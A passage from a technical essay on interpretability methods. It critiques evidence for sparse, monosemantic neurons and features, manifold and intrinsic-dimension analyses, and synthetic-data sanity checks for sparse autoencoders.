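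ICA and SAEs find partly different directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE atom with the largest absolute cosine. Across the audited components, these cosines ranged from 0.08 to 0.75, with a median of 0.42 to 0.44 depending on the model. In GPT-2, the largest absolute cosine between a random direction and 32,000 random atoms would be about 0.15, so the typical match is far better than chance, but the weakest GPT-2 match, at 0.10, is no better than chance.

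ICA components and SAE features also differ in how long they stay active. In a sentence about a bank, a GPT-2 ICA component for finance stayed active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE features more often peaked at one token. Either pattern could be useful to the network, but kurtosis would tend to be higher for the briefer one.

### Sparse firing in the neuron basis

In the residual stream, natural variables could lie along almost any direction. A transformer's MLP neurons are more obvious candidates because they form a privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used these neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's outputs.

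The AI company Goodfire made a broader case for neurons in two publications that autumn. The technical one, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP in such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This is better evidence of sparsity than a histogram because it measures how much the removed activations affect the loss. However, an average loss can hide large increases on a few tokens. If the original loss were 2, the increase would be 0.058, which could come from slightly worse predictions on every token or from a rise of 5.8 on 1% of tokens, which would make the correct token about 330 times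 less probable in those cases.

Some of the sparsity also comes from the neuron's design. Each neuron computes two numbers from its input, passes one through SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), and multiplies the result by the other. A product of two numbers is often small and occasionally very large. To measure this effect, we can model a neuron that has learned nothing in particular by treating the two numbers as independent Gaussians with unit variance. The table compares such neurons with two simpler distributions.

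| Values | Excess kurtosis | Share of squared activation in the strongest 7.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as after a random rotation | 0 | 38% |
| Laplace | 3 | 53% |
| Product neurons with random Gaussian inputs | 19 | 79% |

A layer of these random neurons would keep almost four-fifths of its squared activation if the 92.2% of values smallest in magnitude were set to zero. If the layer were randomly rotated first, it would keep less than two-fifths. So even before training, neurons would score much higher than random directions on this measure. Squared activation does not determine the loss, and a trained model might tolerate ablation much better than we would predict from a random one. But a fair test of what training adds has to compare trained neurons with random neurons of the same design.

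### Does the sparsity hold in other models?

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, object that the sparsity figures come from one model and leave out part of it. Qwen3.6 has a shared expert that processes every token, and the ablation did not touch it. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%. Once one counts the shared expert, the share kept under their rule is about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together is more efficient, and the model then needs 12% to stay within the same loss.

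inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Qwen3 family it rose from 31,000 to 187,000.

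The falling share of active neurons supports the claim that neurons become more selective with scale, although 21.5% is much weaker evidence of selectivity than 7.8%. The rising number of active neurons makes it harder to explain a prediction neuron by neuron. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, an explanation would have to cover 286,000 active neurons per token.

The router can also make an expert neuron look more selective, because the neuron only processes tokens sent to its expert, and those tokens may already have something in common. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with K-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being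 processed.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

A neuron that rarely fires could still have several unrelated functions. Tigges and colleagues checked for this by tracing which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouping activations with similar causes and effects into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the others had only a few modes.

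They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model used them to tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token corpus.

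The 95% figure is the easiest to overrate, because random text is easy to tell apart from a neuron's examples. A description that mentions only US states would distinguish a Colorado neuron's examples from most random passages without identifying Colorado. The simulation test is more demanding because the timing and strength of activations matter, but it still covers mainly strong ones. High description scores are also not enough by themselves, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for SAEs trained on randomised transformers.

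The companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

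Better tools and a more flexible idea of what counts as one job each explain part of the difference. Cammarata argues that during training, neurons begin to respond to things related to what they first detected. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explanation is plausible, and Cammarata could watch the change happen, but a clever observer can connect many pairs of ideas in this way. A useful control would give judges pairs of jobs taken from different neurons and measure how often they called those related too.

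Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one function or several depends partly on which weak activations are counted.

A neuron's output to the residual stream may be easier to classify than the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a problem for studies that call neurons mixed based only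 on their inputs. It also limits what we can learn from kurtosis, which describes when a neuron is active but not what its output does.

Other researchers were less impressed by the broader conclusions. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

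Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a label for a neuron's strongest activations leaves most of the computation unexplained. For example, knowing that a neuron promotes "John" doesn't explain how the model computed that John was the right answer.

### The text can change the signature

All these measurements depend on the text the researchers chose. Suppose a model has a variable that is on for French tokens and off for all others. With no change to the network, the variable's excess kurtosis is about 95 if 1% of the tokens in the corpus are French, about 5 if 10% are, and −2 if half are, which is lower than for a uniform distribution.

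Unusual text could expose jobs that a neuron doesn't show on ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating Goodfire's tests on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. This seems right to me, particularly for rare modes. A neuron that shows only one job across a billion ordinary tokens may have another that appears only on strange inputs, which are often the ones safety researchers care about.

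### What a fair comparison has to match

For residual-stream directions, a fair comparison should preserve the lengths and correlations of the real activations. One way to do this is to whiten the activations, replace each whitened vector with one of the same length in a random direction, and then undo the whitening. The resulting data has no preferred directions except those due to its covariance. Running the whole ICA or SAE search on this data, with the same number of points, shows how much kurtosis or sparsity the search finds by chance.

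A component that passes may still be a mixture of several sparse variables. A harder test compares its kurtosis with that of nearby directions and combinations of a few components. If some of these have higher kurtosis, kurtosis gives little reason to prefer the component.

Controls for neurons should use the same nonlinear function as the neurons themselves. Randomly rotating the activations tests whether the neuron basis is special, which the architecture almost guarantees. To test whether training made the neurons selective, one can compare them with artificial neurons that have random input weights, receive the same tokens, and have inputs scaled to match those of the real neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, those tokens should be the ones the router sends to the expert.

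Annotators should write descriptions of real components and controls without knowing which is which. The two should be presented in random order, with the same number of examples and equally strong activations. Each description should then be tested on how well it predicts activations on new text, including passages that closely resemble the examples but should not activate the component.

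## Measurements: clusters, curves and intrinsic dimension

Kurtosis and firing rates describe one direction at a time. Clusters and manifolds (smooth curves and surfaces) are signatures of the whole activation cloud, and researchers have found both in language models. Showing that the network uses them is harder, because the training text, the analyst's prompts and differences in activation length can produce similar shapes.

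### Looking for separate groups

We can test for a variable with two values by plotting a histogram of the activations' projections onto a direction and looking for two humps. Suppose the activations form two equally large, round Gaussian clusters whose centres are ten standard deviations apart. A histogram along the line between the centres shows two clear humps. But in 768 dimensions, projecting onto a random direction typically shrinks the distance between the centres to about 0.36 standard deviations, so the histogram has a single hump.

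Two humps therefore distinguish a direction from random ones, but they don't identify it exactly. Two equal Gaussians show separate humps whenever their projected centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so any direction within about 78° of the line between the centres would show them. The width of the gap is a better guide. An analyst should measure it on activations that weren't used to find the direction, because with fewer points than dimensions, some direction will almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even groups assigned at random.

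Another approach fits many groups at once. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, modelled activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a mixture of up to 32,000 Gaussian regions. An activation in region k has the form

h = mₖ + Wₖz + noise

where mₖ is the region's centre and the ten columns of Wₖ span the directions in which the region mainly varies. Rotating z and Wₖ together changes nothing, so the method identifies a local subspace but no axes within it.

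Some regions are narrow. One in Llama centres on the word "National", and its local directions separate sports leagues from government committees. Others are broad, such as one for film and television genres. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad. A narrow region is weak evidence that the network has computed a variable, because the current token is already part of the input. The variation inside the region is more interesting because it has to come from the context.

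A mixture model returns as many regions as the analyst requests, so finding regions doesn't show that the groups are separate. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. It classified 61% as sharing a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Happiness and surprise, for example, have their own regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. A smooth surface cut into patches by the mixture model would give the same result, so showing that the groups are separate would also require checking for gaps between neighbouring centres.

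The regions contain information that the models use, but for some variables, knowing an activation's region is not enough. On a benchmark that tests whether changing a few components changes the model's answer in the intended way, the region centres alone scored 86% for a place's continent in Gemma, compared with 72% for SAE features. But for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the score fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions.

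### Two ways to count dimensions

PCA estimates a cloud's dimension as the number of components needed to explain some share of the variance, such as 99%. If the cloud bends, this number exceeds the intrinsic dimension. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it, but PCA needs two components.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN, avoids the problem by looking only at tiny neighbourhoods, where a smooth curve is nearly straight. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, start from each point's distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and take the ratio ρ = r₂/r₁. If the points are locally uniform in d dimensions, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball whose radius is t times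 smaller has t⁻ᵈ of the volume, so

P(ρ > t) = t⁻ᵈ

If F(t) is the share of points whose ratio is at most t, rearranging gives

d = −log(1 − F(t)) / log t

Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to this relationship. For N points, maximum likelihood gives a simpler formula:

d = N / (log ρ₁ + log ρ₂ + … + log ρ_N)

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.6. Their natural logarithms add up to 2.27, so the estimate is 5/2.27 ≈ 2.2, roughly what we would expect for a surface.

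On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions), TwoNN gave a dimension of 2.01. But it is sensitive to noise. When Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to a flat sheet, the estimate was still 2 with about 1,000 points but rose with larger samples, because neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter. They recommend looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate is stable.

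Neither count can identify a network's variables by itself. TwoNN depends only on distances, which stay the same under rotation, so it cannot distinguish one set of axes from another. It also doesn't measure how many variables the network has. If each activation combines 20 freely varying features from a dictionary, the cloud of activations is 20-dimensional around almost every point, whether the dictionary has 10,000 features or a million.

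### Dimension estimates from trained models

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension peaked at about 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 dimensions. Intrinsic dimension also depends on the text, even when the weights are fixed, so a single number cannot describe the network. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shuffling a prompt's tokens raises the intrinsic dimension, which is also higher when the next tokens are harder to predict.

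In image transformers, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) finds that the nonlinear TwoNN estimate for attention heads rises and then falls through the layers, while the linear PCA count keeps growing. The paper attributes the widening gap to curvature in later layers, but separate clusters could produce a gap without any curvature. For example, a hundred short line segments scattered through a high-dimensional space have an intrinsic dimension of one, yet PCA would need about a hundred components. In language models, *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) finds that the nonlinear count reflects the meaning of text, while the linear count reflects more superficial properties.

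Unequal vector lengths can distort estimates of dimension as badly as they distort kurtosis. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) re-examined a finding that the dimension of Pythia's token embeddings grows from 27 to 122 as the model grows from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Quemy reproduced the original numbers, which came from a relative of TwoNN that uses five neighbours, then removed the shortest tenth of the embeddings. The estimates fell to between about 10 and 17 at every model size. Removing a random tenth instead raised the original estimates slightly.

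This happens because, in high dimensions, two typical vectors of length 1 are nearly perpendicular and so about 1.41 apart, but a vector near the origin is only about 1 away from both. A typical embedding's two nearest neighbours are therefore both short vectors, at almost the same distance. If those distances are 1 and 1.005, the logarithm of their ratio is about 0.005, which implies a dimension of 200. Scaling every embedding to length 1 also removed the growth in Pythia.

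Token frequency alone does not explain why some vectors are short. Some of the shortest belong to tokens that never occurred in training, but Quemy found that in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the shortest vectors tend to belong to frequent tokens.

### A formal test for features with several dimensions

A day of the week seems to need two dimensions, since Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. But a two-dimensional plot is not evidence of a two-dimensional feature, because one can plot any two unrelated variables against each other. Engels and colleagues proposed the first formal test to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from such a pair. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it either splits into two independent parts, like the latitude and longitude of a place, or is a mixture, in which part of the distribution lies in a lower-dimensional slice and the rest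 lies elsewhere. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction, because no two are active together.

Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so they also define two scores for a feature f. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts (how much one reveals about the other) over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band:

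M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²])

The maximum is over the direction v and offset c, with ε = 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The values below for three ideal distributions in a plane show why both are necessary.

| Distribution | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two equally common features, never active together | 1 bit | At least 0.5 |
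| Seven equally common points, evenly spaced on a circle | 1.95 bits | 0.29 |

The Gaussian has the lowest mixture index but splits into independent parts. The seven points do fairly well on both scores. But even they are a mixture under the strict definition, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the distribution. The scores are more useful than the definition, but the analyst still has to choose a cutoff.

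To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions. Two atoms could span the plane of a circle, but most points on the circle would need both. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so an SAE is likely to learn many atoms in that plane. The researchers reconstructed activations from one group of atoms at a time and scored the projections of each reconstruction onto pairs of principal components.

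In GPT-2, this produced rings of days, months and twentieth-century years, each in the right order. The rings ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a combination of the two scores, but the months fell to 105th when the scores were combined in another reasonable way. The researchers had already picked out the rings by eye, so the ranking mostly confirms known examples rather than finding new ones. The researchers could not explain why so few of the other high-scoring groups were interpretable.

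### Do models use the circles?

Engels and colleagues then gave models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic even though it has both circles. A circle by itself therefore does not show that a model calculates with it.

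For the other two models, the researchers intervened on the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from its top five principal components to a circle with the days or months evenly spaced around it. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the top five components, perhaps because the other components still held traces of the original day.

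In layer 8 of Mistral, intervening on weekdays with the fitted circle raised the new answer's score to an average of 2.58 above the original answer's, or odds of about 13 to 1. The plane from the SAE atoms gave a difference of 2.01, or odds of about 7 to 1. The SAE plane from layer 8 also transferred better to layer 6, where it still gave 2.32, while the fitted circle from layer 8 had almost no effect. This is decent evidence that the SAE found something more robust than a pattern in 49 prompts.

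The researchers also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended on the angle. Because they averaged away the rest of the activation, the experiment shows that the circle contains enough information to determine the answer, but Mistral may normally use other information too.

A final test checked whether the circle is continuous or just seven clusters. Activations for "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday, and those for "very late on Monday" moved towards Tuesday. Mistral can therefore use the space between the days, although most text about weekdays doesn't produce activations there.

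### Curves that bend through more dimensions

A two-dimensional plot can hide much of a curve's shape. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral's representations of days and months in three dimensions and found that both rings also bend in the third dimension.

They asked whether distance along such a curve reflects distance in the feature. Suppose that when two values of a feature differ by a small amount δ, their activations have a cosine similarity of about 1 − aδ², where a is constant. Two vectors of length one with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, so if the activations are scaled to length one, a small step δ in the feature moves the activation by about √(2a)δ. Adding up these steps shows that the length of a path along the curve is proportional to the distance in the feature, however much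 the curve bends.

For twentieth-century years in GPT-2, the order along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The distances did not match the calendar, because recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues got a much better match, with a correlation of 0.99, by replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The log scale is plausible, but they tried it after the calendar scale failed, so it still needs a test on another model with a different release date.

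The most thorough study of how a model uses such a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must count the characters since the last break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to explain 95% of their variance. A linear readout still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear readout is not evidence that a model stores a variable along one direction.

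Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. First, a curve can keep 150 counts distinguishable using activations of similar lengths, whereas a straight line would need activations of very different lengths. Second, the model can rotate a curve. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the head respond most strongly when the line is nearly full.

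Removing the six-dimensional subspace strongly affected Haiku's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing one count's average activation with another's within that subspace changed whether Haiku ended the line. These experiments are much better evidence for a natural variable than the shape of the curve is.

### Shapes that come from the text or the prompts

Circles can arise without any calculation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found them in simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. In their theory, how much more often two months appear together than chance would predict depends only on the time between them. January is then related to February just as June is to July. The strongest patterns in a table with this symmetry are sine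 waves, so month m has the coordinates

cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

which lie on a circle. Further components complete two cycles a year, three cycles a year and so on, and these make the circle bend. If the association between months decays exponentially with the time between them, the formula gives the two-cycle wave at least half the amplitude of the main one. This would explain why the rings look flat only from above.

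The circle survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, provided the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. Many other words vary with the season, which is enough to put the months in order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain a sphere of celestial objects in large language models.

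Mistral does use one of these circles. But the symmetry of the text is enough to explain why the circles exist, so any claim that a model uses them needs separate evidence.

Prompts can also create low-dimensional shapes. Researchers often study a variable with a template in which only one word changes. If that word is the day of the week, the seven averages span at most six dimensions after centring, regardless of the network. The order of the points is better evidence than their low dimensionality. Seven points placed randomly around a ring would be in weekday order, in either direction, once in 360 times, and twelve points would be in month order about once in 20 million. Searching over many planes makes a chance ring of days more likely, but hardly weakens the evidence from a ring of months.

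### How a sparse dictionary cuts up a curve

An SAE can represent a circle by placing atoms around it, each active on a short arc. Suppose exactly one atom is active at a time, with a coefficient that minimises the error. The table shows the effect of adding atoms.

| Atoms around the circle | Average squared error | Cosine between neighbouring atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 0 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0.71 |
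| 24 | 0.57% | 0.97 |

Each arc looks like a separate feature. For a circle of dates, an annotator might reasonably label the atoms "early March", "mid-March" and so on, even though the network has a single variable for the time of year. The dictionary's size would then determine the number of apparent features.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that standard SAEs can keep reducing their loss on a circle by adding atoms, up to dozens of them. Those atoms are then unavailable for rarer features. If the circle in the table is active on 10% of tokens, adding a 25th atom reduces the total error more than learning a new feature of the same size that occurs on fewer than about one in 22,000 tokens.

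On some shapes the error falls much more slowly than on this circle. Michaud and colleagues assume that the error on a manifold falls as n^(−β) when n atoms are allocated to it, and that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, a growing share of the atoms goes to common manifolds. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only three million features.

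Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. They also found that the loss levelled off early when the points varied in their distance from the centre. Points on the rings in GPT-2 seem to vary in this way, since Engels and colleagues found that the radius varies with the feature's intensity.

### Recognising the pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed set of atoms spans the whole manifold and is active everywhere on it. In shattering, different atoms cover different parts with almost no overlap. In dilution, many redundant atoms overlap, and no small set spans the manifold. They trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and dilution was the typical result. When the concept was calendar years,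 most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in each decade, and others that responded to the decade.

The most direct check is to plot each atom's coefficient against the suspected variable. Gurnee and colleagues did this for Haiku's character count and found ten features with smooth, overlapping peaks, of which two were usually active at a time. Together, the ten features reconstructed the average activations for all 150 counts with only slight kinks.

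Without a suspected variable, an analyst has to group the atoms first. Grouping them by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, works if neighbouring atoms are nearly parallel. It can fail with fewer atoms. The eight in the table have neighbouring cosines of 0.71, so a threshold of 0.8 would split the circle into eight unrelated features. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which atoms are active together. They record each atom as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if not, and fit

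p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The hᵢ terms account for how often each atom is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two atoms. Capture should produce positive links, shattering should produce strong negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. In a test with three atoms each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often atoms are active together, but cosine similarity did not. The test used only nine atoms, but the same method also found the temperature and colour groups in a full dictionary without labels.

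Negative links alone do not prove that a group of atoms represents a curve, because separate categories exclude each other too. For example, a text is rarely in both French and Finnish, but there is no smooth path between the two languages. On a curve, each atom should overlap with its neighbours and exclude more distant atoms. An analyst can also test inputs with intermediate values, such as "very late on Monday". If the coefficients shift gradually from one atom to the next, the atoms are probably pieces of one variable, whereas an abrupt switch suggests separate categories.

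## Controls: known answers, random dictionaries and untrained networks

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations, whether a language model can describe its atoms, and whether the atoms help predict or edit what the network represents. They rarely rely on its tails or clusters alone. An SAE returns a dictionary whatever data it receives, so a high score is informative only if a false decomposition would score lower. Several groups have checked this using synthetic data with known features, SAEs with random parts, or untrained networks. The usual scores are weaker evidence than they look, although some real and random decompositions that were reported to score about the same differ more than they first appear to.

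### Features planted in synthetic data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They made each synthetic activation by adding up about 20 of these directions with varying coefficients. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active at once to match the synthetic data. TopK keeps the 20 largest coefficients on every input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, each of which must also reconstruct the data.

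When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 316,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

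A random dictionary of this size makes codes with up to 50 active atoms unique, so the problem was not that the data allowed several answers. TopK also found the answer when frequencies were equal. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active atoms per input leaves less room for alternatives.

Reconstruction is a poor guide here because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely. Even with random atoms, a greedy search that added 20 atoms, choosing the best-fitting one at each step, could explain more than 80% of a typical vector's squared length.

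Training favors common features because the loss is averaged over inputs. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE that failed to represent the rarest half would therefore lose less than 1% of the variance. Using a spare atom to represent a common feature more accurately usually reduces the error more than using it for a rare one.

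The test is hard, though, because the true directions overlap. If an encoder took the dot product of an activation with each true direction, an active feature would typically give a value of about 1, but more than 50 inactive features would also exceed 1. Real networks may have much less interference than this. On the other hand, the synthetic features were independent, which should make them easier to separate than real ones.

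### The wrong number of active atoms

Korznikov and colleagues could give their SAEs the correct sparsity, but nobody knows the correct value for a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that setting this value too low makes an SAE mix features that tend to occur together.

Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, have size 1 when active, and A accompanies B 80% of the time. An SAE with the correct dictionary but only one active atom per input misses one of the two features whenever both are present, so its average squared error on inputs that contain B is 0.8. If (A + B)/√2 replaces the atom for B, the SAE reconstructs the pair perfectly and has an error of 0.5 when B occurs alone, which lowers the average to 0.1. Training the SAE to minimize reconstruction error therefore favors the wrong dictionary.

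Very small errors in the sparsity level can have this effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five perpendicular features, two of them active on average, and made one feature correlate with the other four. An SAE allowed two active atoms learned all five features. They started another SAE at the correct dictionary but allowed it only 1.8 active atoms on average, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The atoms for the four features each picked up some of the fifth, in a negative amount when the correlation was negative. In a language model, an atom for French poetry might likewise contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

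In a larger toy model, with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE restricted to five active atoms had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same restriction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when the sparsity level is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active atoms, where an SAE with the correct dictionary could score worse than one that badly mixes features.

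Allowing too many active atoms also mixes features, but in the toy model many atoms were still correct. SAEs that started with too many active atoms and gradually moved to the right number learned the correct features, while those that started with too few did not fully recover.

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine between atoms, since atoms that contain pieces of the same features should overlap. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true sparsity. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active atoms, and performance on a large set of probing tasks peaked at about the same point. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active atoms.

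This is decent evidence that those SAEs are too sparse, but the measure is imprecise. On one layer of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range. A single sparsity level may also not suit every atom, because at 750 active atoms some seemed to become purer while others became more mixed.

### A larger synthetic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The features have unequal frequencies and correlations. About two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when a more general one, such as "dog", is active. Interference is much milder than in the 100-dimensional test, and by the same rough estimate, almost no inactive feature would look like an active one.

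The SAEs had 4,096 atoms because real SAEs probably have fewer atoms than the network has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each atom as a detector for the feature it matched best and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, scored about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information for a higher score.

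Reconstruction was again a misleading measure of feature recovery. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose atoms one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data better and recovered the features worse. A more flexible encoder can apparently exploit accidental overlaps between atoms.

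It's hard to say from these experiments which type of SAE is best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on this benchmark, and Matryoshka SAEs came last, behind BatchTopK, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features better than BatchTopK. The two groups used different measures of recovery, and their training settings may also have differed. Both agree that an SAE can reconstruct its input well while recovering features poorly.

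Synthetic data can also test the benchmarks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on these planted features and checked whether the SAEs that recovered the features better also scored higher on the benchmarks. Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few atoms, did fairly well. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with true recovery in most versions of the test.

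Two other tests did badly. In Liu and Han's experiments, ICA often beat SAEs on an atom-removal test. At that test's standard setting, the score had essentially no correlation with recovery, so Liu and Han's result now looks like weak evidence for ICA. The other test removes atoms to correct a classifier that relies on a misleading cue. It scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

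### Freezing part of an SAE at random

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, but a researcher can still build an SAE that should not be able to find them. Korznikov and colleagues did this in three ways:

- A frozen decoder has random atoms that never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- A soft-frozen decoder also starts with random atoms and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
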